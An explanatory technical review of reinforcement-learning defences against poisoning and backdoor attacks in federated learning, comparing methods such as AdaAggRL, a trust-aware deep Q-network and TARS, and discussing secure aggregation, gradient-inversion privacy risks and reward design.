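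The large gaps appear under the learned attack. On MNIST, AdaAggRL scores 0.956, compared with 0.438 for FLTrust and 0.490 for norm clipping. On CIFAR-10, AdaAggRL scores 0.753 and FLTrust 0.645. FLTrust's lower score on MNIST is odd, because MNIST is by far the easier task.

Some of the competing methods' scores under this attack may come from very small tests. FLTrust's score on MNIST is 0.4375, exactly 14 out of 32, and Krum's 0.1563 is 5 out of 32. AdaAggRL's 0.9559 doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 32. If FLTrust was tested on only 32 images, chance could move its score by about 17 points in either direction. AdaAggRL would still be ahead of FLTrust on MNIST, where the gap is 52 points, but the size of that gap would be uncertain.

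When there is no attack, AdaAggRL performs about as well as FedAvg on evenly split MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, and slightly better on unevenly split MNIST. This matters because a server may run a defence for years without facing an attack.

#### Two newer defences

A separate experiment on CIFAR-10, with only 100 rounds of training, compares AdaAggRL with two defences from 2023, FedDefender and FedVal. FedDefender makes honest clients' training more tolerant of attacks, and FedVal scores the clients' updates on validation data held by the server.

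| Method | Inner-product manipulation | Local model poisoning | Explicit boosting | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDefender | 0.471 | 0.420 | 0.101 | 0.415 |
| FedVal | 0.605 | 0.098 | 0.434 | 0.139 |
| AdaAggRL | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.711 |

Neither rival method resists all four attacks. However, FedDefender runs on the clients, so a server could combine it with its own screening rule. Wang and colleagues don't state which aggregation rule they paired it with.

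#### Removing one score at a time

Wang and colleagues also tested AdaAggRL without some of its scores. Under local model poisoning, removing either $S_{cl}$ or $S_R$ slowed training and made accuracy fluctuate more. Under explicit boosting, removing both comparisons with the average, $S_{cg}$ and $S_{lg}$, did much more harm. In some cases, the attackers' reconstructed data were consistently wrong, so they scored well for steadiness despite being far from other clients' data.

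This result limits AdaAggRL's advantage for honest clients with unusual data, which do well on $S_{cl}$ but badly on the other two comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent can give those two less weight when clients' data differ strongly, but this would also weaken the only scores that can expose a steady attacker. The agent has to balance accepting unusual clients against detecting steady attackers. None of these tests replaces the agent with fixed mixing weights to check how much its learning contributes.

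#### Up to 95% malicious clients

On unevenly split MNIST, Wang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from zero to 95% under local model poisoning and explicit boosting. AdaAggRL tolerated up to 90%, with a slight loss of accuracy. FLTrust, a fixed formula that uses clean reference data, also tolerated 90%, so AdaAggRL was no more robust in this test. The other rules failed under local model poisoning once about 30% of clients were malicious.

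AdaAggRL's result is hard to explain. With 90 of the 100 clients malicious, a third of the rounds would contain no honest client if the server picked 10 at random, as in the main experiments. In such a round, FLTrust can give every client a score of zero, but AdaAggRL has to admit at least one attacker unless its threshold factor is exactly 1. In most other rounds, attackers supply eight or nine of the ten sets of images used to compute the average, so comparisons with the average should favour them. Perhaps the global model recovers quickly once honest clients return, or perhaps these attacks do little damage in a single round. Wang and colleagues don't discuss it.

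### Does the defence break the promise of privacy?

Federated learning is meant to keep clients' data private, but AdaAggRL's protocol requires the server to run a known privacy attack on every participating client in every round. Privacy researchers usually guard against such attacks by an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates it receives.

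Such concerns have already affected a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*). Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers didn't extend the project. A server that performs the inversion on purpose would presumably be harder to approve.

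Wang and colleagues reply that they don't aim for precise reconstruction. They write that with 16 images and 30 steps, the results capture the general character of a client's data but show no discernible detail. They don't print any reconstructed images or measure how closely the reconstructions resemble the originals.

Other experiments support them on this point. Guo and colleagues ran the same inversion method for 24,000 steps, 800 times as many, and still found its performance unsatisfactory in realistic conditions. Larger batches, sharper images, better-trained models and several steps of local training all made reconstruction harder. When they treated a client's whole update as a single gradient, as AdaAggRL does, the reconstructed CIFAR-100 images scored only 0.13 to 0.23 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1.

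Whether images can be recovered also depends on the network's design. Valadi and colleagues couldn't recover meaningful images from a standard ResNet-18 when clients used its normal training mode. AdaAggRL's clients train this type of network on CIFAR-10. A version with the same layers in a different order did leak recognisable images. They warn that small networks and low-resolution images, both common in medical imaging, resemble the cases they found vulnerable. AdaAggRL's experiments on digits and clothing also use a small network and low-resolution images.

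The reply is weaker as a guarantee, because the server chooses the number of steps and clients can't check it. Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy under local model poisoning on MNIST rose from 0.955 with 10 steps to 0.964 with 30 and 0.966 with 50. These gains are small, but they give the server a reason to run more steps. A limit on steps also does nothing against methods that don't work step by step. *Learning to Invert* (2022) trains a separate model to turn an update directly into data, although Guo and colleagues note that training it requires a dataset similar to the clients'.

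Any server that receives individual updates could attempt such attacks, including one that runs plain FedAvg. The usual protection is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. AdaAggRL and the other agents described so far can't work with secure aggregation alone, because they have to examine each client separately. Krum and FLTrust have the same limitation. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) tries to provide both privacy and robustness to malicious clients, and includes tests of whether inversion attacks can recover images from its protected models.

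Even if the server can reconstruct only blurred images, the general character of a client's data can be sensitive. A hospital may not want the server to learn which diseases its patients have, even if no individual record is recognisable. Valadi and colleagues leave open how much updates reveal about attributes, distributions and patterns across rounds when full reconstruction fails. AdaAggRL is designed to extract information about distributions and compare it over time. With 10 of 100 clients taking part in each of 500 rounds, the server examines each client about 50 times. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage that accumulates over rounds and generative models that improve reconstructions among the extensions of gradient inversion.

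If the privacy reply is correct and 30 steps on a ResNet-18 recover almost nothing about the images, the similarity scores on CIFAR-10 can't reflect the clients' data very well. The scores may work because similar updates lead to similar reconstructions, whatever those reconstructions show. If so, the server could perhaps compare each client's updates over time directly, without reconstructing any data. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

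## What can an agent do when trust must be inferred over many rounds?

For each client, AdaAggRL keeps only one earlier reconstruction and a count of past failures. A server can also keep a running estimate of how likely each client is to be malicious. This estimate is most useful against attackers whose updates look ordinary in any single round.

Honest updates vary from round to round because each client trains on random samples of its data. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that attackers can hide a small shift inside this variation. Suppose honest clients' updates to one parameter average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a malicious client's updates average 0.6 with the same standard deviation. In a single round, an update of 0.6 is unremarkable. But over 25 rounds, the average of an honest client's updates has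 a standard deviation of only 0.1, so an average of 0.6 is four standard deviations below the honest average.

"Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization" proves that, on some learning tasks, attackers can leave any aggregation rule without memory, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, with a permanent error, even if all clients' data come from the same distribution. The error grows with the malicious share and with the variance of honest updates. The paper proposes that every client send a running average of its gradients, which smooths out the honest noise but not a steady shift introduced by attackers.

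History helps only if the same clients stay malicious. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the proof also covers rules with memory. In a small simulation with three workers, *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) found that running averages of any length left a lasting error when the attacker's identity kept changing.

### Turning noisy signs into a belief

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent never sees the true state, which here includes whether each client is honest. It receives observations that are more likely in some states than in others. The agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible state based on its observations so far, and it uses this belief to choose its actions.

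For a single client, let $b$ be the probability that it is malicious. After an observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

$$b' = \frac{P(o \mid \text{malicious})\, b}{P(o \mid \text{malicious})\, b + P(o \mid \text{honest})\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose the server starts with $b = 0.2$ and has a check that flags malicious clients in 60% of rounds and honest clients in 20%.

| Round | Result of the check | Calculation | New belief |
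|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16) | 0.43 |
| 2 | Flagged | 0.257 / (0.257 + 0.114) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Not flagged | 0.277 / (0.277 + 0.246) | 0.53 |

One flag doesn't condemn the client, and one clean round doesn't clear it.

Combining results from many rounds reduces random errors but makes systematic ones worse. The calculation treats each round's result as independent evidence, which is wrong for an honest client with rare data. If those data trigger the check ten times in a row, the calculated probability that the client is malicious rises above 99.99%, although all ten flags have the same innocent cause.

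*TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) builds an agent around this kind of belief. The server has a quick but fallible check, and the agent decides which clients to check in each round. Its reward rises as the belief becomes more certain and falls with the number of checks. Once the belief is certain enough, the server pauses training and thoroughly audits the suspects' training records.

In 400 simulated tests with five clients, the server made 28 misjudgments with this agent, compared with 48 when it chose whom to check at random. The tests measured whether the server found the malicious clients, not how accurate the global model became. Scaling up would be hard because the belief covers every combination of honest and malicious clients, and their number doubles with each added client. The audit also requires clients to hand over information that federated learning normally lets them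 keep.

### The trust-aware deep Q-network

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Vedant Palit, October 2025) uses a belief to set aggregation weights. Palit presents it as the first federated learning defence to use a partially observable process, but Su and colleagues had already used one to find malicious clients.

The server measures three things about each client's model:

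- the cosine similarity between the client's model and the global model
- how far the size of its update is from the median size
- how much the model changes accuracy on a small server validation set

These signals update the belief about the client by Bayes' rule. The server also combines them into an anomaly score $A$ and multiplies the client's trust score by a factor that depends on $A$ and on the quality of its contribution, $C$:

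$$TS_{t+1} = TS_t \times (1 - \lambda A + \eta C)$$

Trust starts at 1, with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.2$. If a client has $A = 0.8$ and $C = 0.1$ in every round, its trust falls by 22% each time and reaches 0.08 after ten rounds.

The deep Q-network observes the signals and beliefs and chooses whether to increase, reduce or hold each client's trust. Palit doesn't explain how this choice enters the formula above. The server then multiplies each client's FedAvg weight by that client's trust score. As with AdaAggRL, the weights as printed in the paper no longer sum to one.

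The reward adds validation accuracy to a score for correctly penalising malicious clients, then subtracts half the penalty for wrongly penalising honest clients and half the attack's success rate. Calculating the reward therefore requires knowing who is malicious, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real federation.

#### What the agent learned about its clients

Palit tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five of which took part in each round. One in five clients was malicious. The attackers planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to 10% of their training images and relabelling those images as class 0. The attack success rate is the share of patched test images for which the backdoor works.

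ROC-AUC measures detection as the probability that the server ranks a randomly chosen malicious client as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Round | Accuracy | Attack success | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 1.1% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42.0% | 20.4% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 54.0% | 18.7% | 0.52 |
| 30 | 56.8% | 26.1% | 0.51 |
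| 40 | 58.0% | 38.6% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 62.3% | 42.9% | 0.50 |

The model learned both its task and the backdoor. Detection fell to chance within 20 rounds, although it should improve as evidence accumulates. Palit writes that the beliefs separate early and then stabilise, but this separation is of little use if clients end up in the wrong groups.

One possible cause is the cosine signal, which compares whole models instead of updates. If an update is a tenth as long as the global model, the cosine is at least 0.995 whichever way the update points. The validation signal is also weak here, because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary images.

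The attackers may also have changed between rounds. In the appendix, Palit assigns the malicious role in each round by a "vulnerability score" but doesn't define the score. If the role moved between clients, a client's past behaviour would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the next round.

It is also unclear how much the agent had learned by then, because Palit doesn't give the number of steps per round. The agent's share of random actions falls from 100% to 1% over 5,000 steps. If each participating client counted as one step, 50 rounds would provide only 250 steps, and the agent would still choose at random about 95% of the time.

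#### Comparisons and ablations

Palit claims that the method substantially outperforms fixed robust rules, but the experiments compare it only with three other agents: one that chose at random, one that used Q-learning with a linear function instead of a neural network, and one that adjusted its policy directly from the rewards.

| Agent | Accuracy | Attack success | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 61.5% | 41.4% | 0.53 |
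| Linear Q-learning | 16.0% | 30.4% | 0.57 |
| Policy gradient | 15.9% | 26.9% | 0.51 |
| Random | 16.3% | 36.1% | 0.51 |

The deep Q-network has by far the highest accuracy, but also the highest attack success rate. The other agents' low accuracy is more likely due to the agents themselves than to the attack, since a backdoor is supposed to leave ordinary accuracy intact. They may have lowered so many trust scores that the global model's parameters shrank. Plain FedAvg, which is equivalent to leaving every trust score at 1, might have matched the deep Q-network. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that the agent provides any protection.

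Removing signals made little difference. Attack success was 42.8% with all three signals, 45.4% without the validation signal and 47.0% with the cosine alone. The standard deviations across runs were between 4 and 6 points, so these gaps could be due to chance. Accuracy was about 62% in all three cases.

How much the clients' data differed mattered more. Between the most different and the most similar data, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 67.1% and attack success fell from 61.1% to 44.2%. ROC-AUC stayed between 0.51 and 0.58 across the range, so the agent had trouble finding attackers even when honest clients resembled each other.

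### TARS: using trust to choose a rule

In 2025, Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues introduced an agent called TARS in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selection for Robust Federated Learning under Adaptive Adversaries*. Like FedStrategist, TARS chooses an aggregation rule for each round from a list that includes Krum, the median and FLTrust, instead of setting client weights.

The server calculates a trust score $\tau$ between 0 and 1 for each client from its model's loss on validation data, its cosine similarity to the global model and the size of its update. It then blends the new score with the old ones:

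$$\hat\tau_t = \beta\, \hat\tau_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, \tau_t$$

Every client starts with a trust of 1. With $\beta = 0.8$ (an example value, since Ahmed and colleagues don't report theirs), three rounds with a score of 0.2 lower a client's trust to 0.84, then 0.71, then 0.61.

The agent sees only three numbers: the last round's accuracy, its loss and the clients' average trust. If eight of ten clients have a trust of 1.0 and two have 0.1, the average is 0.82, the same as if all ten had 0.82. The agent can learn that something is wrong but not which clients are causing it, so it relies on the chosen rule to deal with them.

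The reward combines accuracy, loss and average trust. The server calculates trust before it applies the rule, so in each round the trust term is the same for every rule. It can influence the choice of rule only through later rounds.

TARS uses ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a table of values instead of a neural network. The server has to divide three continuous numbers into levels to make the table. Even with three levels for each number and five rules, the table would have 135 entries, and the experiments' 30 rounds could update at most 30 of them. Ahmed and colleagues don't describe any training before those rounds.

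The reported results are for ten clients with non-IID data, including two malicious clients that flipped labels or added random noise to their updates. SARA, an earlier method, also chooses among rules but doesn't use trust scores.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.3% | 41.2% |
| Krum | 83.6% | 58.7% |
| Trimmed mean / median | 82.4% | 53.0% |
| SARA | 94.8% | 76.9% |
| FLTrust | 95.2% | 77.6% |
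| TARS | 97.7% | 80.5% |

TARS leads FLTrust by 2.5 points on MNIST and 2.9 on CIFAR-10. A method that switches between rules can beat each of them only if the best rule changes during training.

However, the source of these numbers is doubtful. Ahmed and colleagues write that all their round-by-round figures agree with the cited literature or were "derived by careful synthesis of referenced figures", so some may come from other papers' charts rather than from tests under the same conditions.

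Their figures for how often each method used the best rule on MNIST, including 93.6% for TARS, are also inconsistent. The figure for a fixed rule should be the share of rounds in which that rule was best. But the shares for FedAvg, Krum, the trimmed mean or median, and FLTrust total 160%, which would require ties in many rounds. They also promise in the introduction to test against sign flipping and against attackers that behave honestly at first, but they don't report results for either.

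### Choosing clients by their record

Earlier agents used trust to decide which clients to invite. *Empowering Trustworthy Client Selection in Edge Federated Learning Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Tariq, Lakas and colleagues, 2023) combined Q-learning with trust and reputation scores. *A Trust and Data Quality-Based Dynamic Node Selection and Aggregation Optimization* (Tariq, Sallabi and colleagues, 2024) used a deep Q-network with a trust score based on a client's past accuracy, how often its contributions succeeded and how consistently it took part. This second agent also learns how often the server should aggregate.

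Reliable participation is useful to a server but isn't evidence of honesty, because an attacker can take part in every round and an honest client with a poor connection will miss some. A score based on successful contributions can also reinforce itself, since a client that the server rarely picks has few chances to raise its score.

### What secure aggregation hides

Palit argues that most learning-based defences unrealistically assume the server can see every update. Many real systems use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, and Palit offers the partially observable formulation to address this.

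Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) developed such a protocol at Google in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 4, 7 and 1 and calculate modulo 100. Client 1 adds 30, which client 2 subtracts. Client 1 also adds 55 and client 2 adds 80, and client 3 subtracts both. The server receives 89, 57 and 66. Each number looks random, but their total is 212, or 12 modulo 100, which is the correct sum.

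The full protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that every client follows the protocol honestly. If client 3 sends −50 instead of 1, its masked value looks just as random. *CQSA* (2026) notes that secure aggregation limits the server's ability to detect malicious clients.

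Palit's method doesn't overcome this limit, because it calculates all three signals from each client's separate model. Palit simulates secure aggregation by removing one or two of the signals, but even the remaining cosine requires the client's own model. The simulated server therefore makes fewer measurements but still sees individual models, whereas under secure aggregation it would see only their sum. TARS also needs individual models to calculate its trust scores.

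Even with better inference, the server would still need a way to act on its belief. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, point out that a server that has only the sum of the updates can scale only that total. Suppose it wants to halve the influence of one of five clients. Shrinking the total by 10% would shrink the honest updates too and leave the suspect's share at one fifth. The server could ask the suspect to halve its update before masking it, but a malicious client would ignore the request.

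### What a server can still learn from sums

A server that sees only the sum of client updates can still choose which clients take part in each round and learn from how the sum changes with that choice. Suppose one of 100 clients is malicious and the server can reliably recognise a corrupted sum. If the sum from a round with ten clients is corrupted, the probability that each of them is the attacker rises from 1% to 10%. If another corrupted round includes only two of those ten, the probability rises to 50% for each of the two. These probabilities are a belief in the sense defined above, and the server can calculate them without seeing individual updates.

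Pejó and colleagues did something similar with simple scores. Clients gain a point when a round they join improves the model more than the previous round did, and lose a point when the next round does better or when accuracy falls. In one test, a single attacker among five clients reversed its updates. After 100 rounds, its average score was 23 to 27 points below the honest clients'. With 100 clients, the gap was only 1.4 to 5 points. All clients' data came from the same distribution, so the tests don't show how an honest client with unusual data would score.

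Pejó and colleagues regard this as a privacy leak because it reveals the quality of individual clients' data. They suggest preventing it by having every client take part in every round or by hiding which clients took part. Either measure would also remove the evidence a server needs to find attackers.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) makes this trade-off explicit. It divides the clients into overlapping groups, and the server sees the sum for each group. In the paper's smallest example, one group contains clients 1, 2 and 4 and the other clients 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group's model performs badly, the malicious client must be 1 or 4, because client 2 also belongs to the second group. The server calculates how likely each client is to be malicious, removes the suspects and aggregates the rest securely.

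This weakens privacy, because each client's update is now hidden among those of three clients instead of five. The method fails if every group contains an attacker, because the server then flags every client. Xhemrishi and colleagues tested it only against data poisoning.

Cryptography can provide more detail without revealing the updates. *FORTA* (2025) describes protocols in which the server compares clients by the distances between their updates. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) spreads the work over several servers, which apply Krum, the trimmed mean or FLTrust to encrypted updates. The updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest.

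These systems use fixed rules, but an agent could in principle work with the same information. FedAA's agent would be easiest to adapt because it observes only sums of distances. The trust-aware deep Q-network would also need a way to test each client's hidden model on validation data, and AdaAggRL would have to reconstruct data from an update that the protocol is designed to hide.

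## What does the reward teach the agent, and what can it miss?

An agent's reward determines how it uses what it observes about the clients. Most of the agents described so far learn from a single score per round or trial, which the server calculates by testing a merged model on a small labelled dataset. Their training therefore discourages only harm that lowers this score.

### Four rewards for the same two choices

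Suppose a server has ten clients and its current global model has a loss of 0.60. Merging all ten clients' models with equal weights would give an accuracy of 0.86. The agent has two other options. Choice A divides the weight among eight clients and gives an accuracy of 0.88 and a loss of 0.50. Choice B uses only five clients and gives an accuracy of 0.90 and a loss of 0.52.

| Reward | Used by | Choice A | Choice B | Better choice |
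|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | FedAA | 0.88 | 0.90 | B |
| Gain over equal weights | FedDRL, for setting weights | 0.02 | 0.04 | B |
| Fall in loss | GAAvernor, AdaAggRL | 0.10 | 0.08 | A |
| Gain plus a bonus per client | FedDRL, for screening | 82 | 54 | A |

The last row applies Chen and colleagues' formula with accuracy as a fraction and example factors of 100 for accuracy and 10 per client. If accuracy were in percentage points, the rewards would be 280 and 450, and B would have the higher reward.

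Within a round, accuracy and the accuracy gain over equal weights rank the choices in the same order, because the baseline is the same for every choice. Loss can produce a different order because it also depends on the model's confidence. For example, suppose there are two images with two possible labels each. A model that gives both correct labels a probability of 0.51 gets both images right, with an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.45 gets only one right, but its average loss is lower, at 0.40.

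Loss is a finer measure than accuracy. Accuracy on 100 images moves in steps of one percentage point, so many small changes in the weights produce the same reward, while almost any change affects the loss. But a single bad answer can dominate the loss. If a model gives the correct label of one image a probability of 0.001, that image alone adds 0.07 to the average loss over 100 images, more than three times the difference between A and B.

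The rewards also favour different behaviour over many rounds. Suppose two agents end with the same global model after 100 rounds, but one nearly reached its final performance by round 10 and the other only by round 90. If the reward is the fall in loss each round, both agents earn the same total without discounting. The faster agent earns much more when the reward is accuracy, because it gets a high reward in every round from the tenth onwards.

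Raw accuracy rises as training progresses, even if the agent chooses poor weights. The agent in *FedAA* observes only normalised sums of distances, and these don't show whether a reward of 0.85 came from good weights or from a late round. Subtracting the accuracy of an equal-weight merge from the reward fixes this but hides lasting damage. If an attacker has already harmed the global model, all the clients start training from the harmed version. The agent's merge and the equal-weight merge both lose accuracy, and the difference between them may not change.

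### How much of the reward is chance?

A validation set is a sample, so the accuracy measured on it differs from the accuracy the model would have on all possible images. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error (the typical size of this difference) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3 percentage points with 100 images and about 1 point with 1,000. With ten images it would be 9.5 points. This helps explain why GAAvernor, whose server held fewer than ten restaurant reviews, used loss instead of accuracy.

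If the server tested choices A and B on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.4 points. That is too much to detect a client whose model costs the merge half a point. Testing both on the same images is far more precise, because images that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Only the images on which they disagree matter. If $b$ is the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right, the standard error of the difference is roughly

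$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 1,000 images and disagree on 20, with A right on 6 of those and B on 14. B leads by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.45 points, a third of what separate test sets would give. Reusing the images suits this task well because models merged from the same clients with slightly different weights agree on most images. The agent gets this precision whether its reward is raw accuracy or the gain over a baseline.

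But an agent that reuses the same images can also learn to favor weights that happen to score well on those images. Suppose the server tries 100 equally good sets of weights, and chance moves each score independently by about 0.45 points. The best of the 100 scores will typically be about 1.1 points too high. More trials increase this error, and further rounds don't average it out if the images never change. A server that trains its agent on repeated trial merges, as FedDRL's does, therefore needs separate images to measure how good the chosen weights are.

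### Why accuracy misses backdoors

If a backdoor's trigger is a small patch that no validation image contains, the backdoor can work every time without changing the reward.

Some backdoors don't need a patch added to the image, such as one that makes a model classify certain green cars as birds. If 2 of 1,000 validation images show such cars, a backdoor that always works lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, well within the noise. More images would reduce the noise but wouldn't make the effect larger.

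An accuracy reward may encourage the agent to keep an attacker. A client that plants a backdoor usually also trains on plenty of correct examples, so its model can improve the merged model's ordinary accuracy. Excluding that client would then lower the agent's reward. FedDRL also gives the agent a bonus for each client it keeps, which adds to this incentive.

Researchers knew about this problem before they built most of these agents. *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting* (2019) notes that a model with a patch-triggered backdoor can behave normally on clean data. In its experiments, the backdoor succeeded easily under FedAvg. Other aggregation rules slowed the backdoor, but its success rate still passed 70% within 100 rounds. The paper's method, a reweighting rule that uses no agent, kept the success rate stable.

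#### A reward that includes the attack

The FedDRL and FedAA experiments include no backdoor attacks. The AdaAggRL experiments include explicit boosting, in which attackers train the model to make specific mistakes, but overall accuracy under this attack doesn't show how often the model made those mistakes.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* provides a more direct test, because its agent's reward penalizes the backdoor's success. Even so, the global model learned the backdoor along with its ordinary task. Another of Palit's experiments shows that accuracy is a poor measure of whether a backdoor works. Two settings that differed slightly in how similar the clients' data were had almost the same accuracy, 59.5% and 59.6%, but the backdoor worked 59% of the time in one and 41% in the other.

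The size of the penalty may partly explain why it didn't work. The reward weights accuracy by 1 and attack success by 0.5, so one extra point of accuracy offsets two extra points of attack success. The reported rewards also don't fit the printed formula. They average 8.45 in the first round, but the formula can't exceed 2 if each term lies between 0 and 1. The appendix describes the reward in terms of accuracy gains and the change in attack success. If the agent learned from these changes, a backdoor would lower the reward only while its success rate was rising, and an established backdoor would bring no further penalty.

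A real server couldn't calculate this penalty anyway, because it would need to know the attackers' patch and the class they chose, and by then it would already have discovered the backdoor.

### When the validation set leaves people out

The mix of classes in the validation set also determines how much each client's data count in the reward. Suppose one merged model is 95% accurate on two classes of images and 50% accurate on the other eight, while another is 70% accurate on all ten. On a balanced set, the first scores 59% and the second 70%. If the set instead contains 100 images of each of the two favoured classes and only 10 of each of the others, the two classes make up 71% of it, and the first model scores 82% while the second stays at 70%. An agent trained on the skewed set would learn to prefer the first model, which is less accurate for clients with images from the other eight classes.

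He and colleagues tested FedAA on CIFAR-10 with a set of exactly this composition, favouring aeroplanes and cars, and compared it with balanced sets of three sizes. The variance measures how much accuracy differs between clients.

| Validation set | Images | Mean accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 10 per class | 100 | 0.842 | 0.023 |
| Balanced, 50 per class | 500 | 0.854 | 0.015 |
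| Balanced, 100 per class | 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.024 |
| Skewed | 280 | 0.855 | 0.043 |

Compared with the largest balanced set, the skewed set lowered accuracy by 2 points and nearly doubled the variance. The lower accuracy may be due to the skewed set's smaller size, since a balanced set of 500 images gave almost the same accuracy. Size doesn't explain the higher variance, because both smaller balanced sets had a variance of 0.023 or less.

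The effect was weaker on easier tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, the variance rose from 0.038 to 0.047 with no change in accuracy, and on handwritten digits the skewed set made no difference. The scores probably come from models that clients had retrained on their own data, so the shared model may have become more uneven than these figures suggest.

He and colleagues explain that the agent might learn which clients have more images of the favoured classes and give them more weight. FedAA's agent can do this only indirectly, because it observes distances between models, not the contents of clients' data. An agent that observed each model's accuracy on the skewed set, as FedDRL's does, could identify those clients much more easily.

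A balanced set doesn't guarantee fairness either. A model that is 97% accurate on eight digits and 65% accurate on the other two averages 90.6%, so it earns a higher accuracy reward than a model that is 90% accurate on all ten. This is close to what happened in FedAA, where accuracy on the 5s and 9s settled at around 65% despite a balanced set. The server could base the reward on the lowest class accuracy instead, but that would be much noisier, since with 100 images per class the standard error at 65% accuracy is nearly 5 points.

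Collecting a representative set is also harder than collecting a small one. He and colleagues suggest that a company could hire people to label images, or that Google could get data for next-word prediction from employees who use its keyboard. But employees of a technology company probably don't write like the general public, and the server can't examine the clients' data to measure the difference.

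### Letting clients with rare data back in

Jiang, Ma and colleagues, in *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (2024), try to protect honest clients with unusual data by letting clients vote to readmit rejected models. The server first filters the models by distance, as in FedAA, and merges the $K$ models that pass. It then sends the rejected models to all the clients. Each client tests them on its own test data and votes for any that are at least as accurate as the global model. The server readmits any model that wins more than half the votes.

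Voting takes time, so the server doesn't wait for the result. It continues with the next round and adds readmitted models when the votes arrive. If $M_B$ is the merged model from the distance filter and $M_q$ a readmitted model with weight $w_q$, the new global model is

$$M_G = \frac{M_B + \sum_q w_q M_q}{1 + \sum_q w_q}$$

A single readmitted model with a weight of 0.5 therefore makes up a third of the new global model.

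A deep Q-network chooses each weight from a short list. It observes the round number, how far the voting lags behind, the readmitted model's accuracy and its share of the votes. The reward is the accuracy gained by mixing that one model into the global model:

$$r = \text{Acc}\big((1-w)M_G + wM_q\big) - \text{Acc}(M_G)$$

This reward measures one client's contribution directly, whereas FedDRL's screening reward gives shared credit to a whole subset. However, the same weight gives the client different shares in the reward calculation and the merge. With $w = 0.5$, the reward is computed on a model in which the client has a share of one half, but the server then merges the client's model with a share of one third, or less if the server also readmits other models.

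#### The voters need rare data too

Suppose the global model recognises 98% of the digits 1 to 9 but no zeros, and a rejected client's model recognises 95% of every digit. If 10% of a voter's test images are zeros, the client's model wins by 95% to 88%. If only 1% are zeros, it loses by 95% to 97%. Zeros have to make up just over 3% of the test images for the client to win the vote.

Jiang and colleagues therefore supplement each client's test data with samples from a small outside dataset that contains every class. They compare this to fault diagnosis, where a company may have no fault data for training but can still get some for testing. Like FedAA, the framework needs representative test data, but it needs them on most clients instead of on the server.

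#### Results with one rare client

The experiments used ten clients. Seven were ordinary, two were malicious, and one was the only client with images of zeros (or, on CIFAR-10, of aeroplanes). The malicious clients relabelled all their training images as a single class and voted at random. The distance filter kept five models per round, and voting began after 100 of the 500 rounds.

Jiang and colleagues compared their framework with FedAvg, multi-Krum and FLAME. Multi-Krum merges several of the models Krum scores best, while FLAME groups models by cosine similarity, clips them and adds noise. On handwritten digits, the framework with a pre-trained agent beat FedAvg by 8.0 percentage points, multi-Krum by 7.0 and FLAME by 6.8. On CIFAR-10, it beat them by 13.3, 8.2 and 6.4 points, respectively.

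Multi-Krum and FLAME always excluded the rare client, so their models couldn't recognise its class, the digit zero. Zeros are about a tenth of all handwritten digits, and missing all of them would account for the framework's entire lead over these two methods. The experiment shows that readmitting a client whose class is otherwise missing helps a lot, but not how the framework would treat a client with a milder difference, such as unusual handwriting, whose model would improve accuracy by much less.

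The framework also recognised the rare class poorly when it gave readmitted models a fixed weight of 1/6, so that a single readmitted model made up one seventh of the merged model. The agents usually chose larger weights, and gave the rare client more weight than the ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that learned weights are necessary, but they tried only one fixed weight, and a larger one such as 0.5 might have worked just as well.

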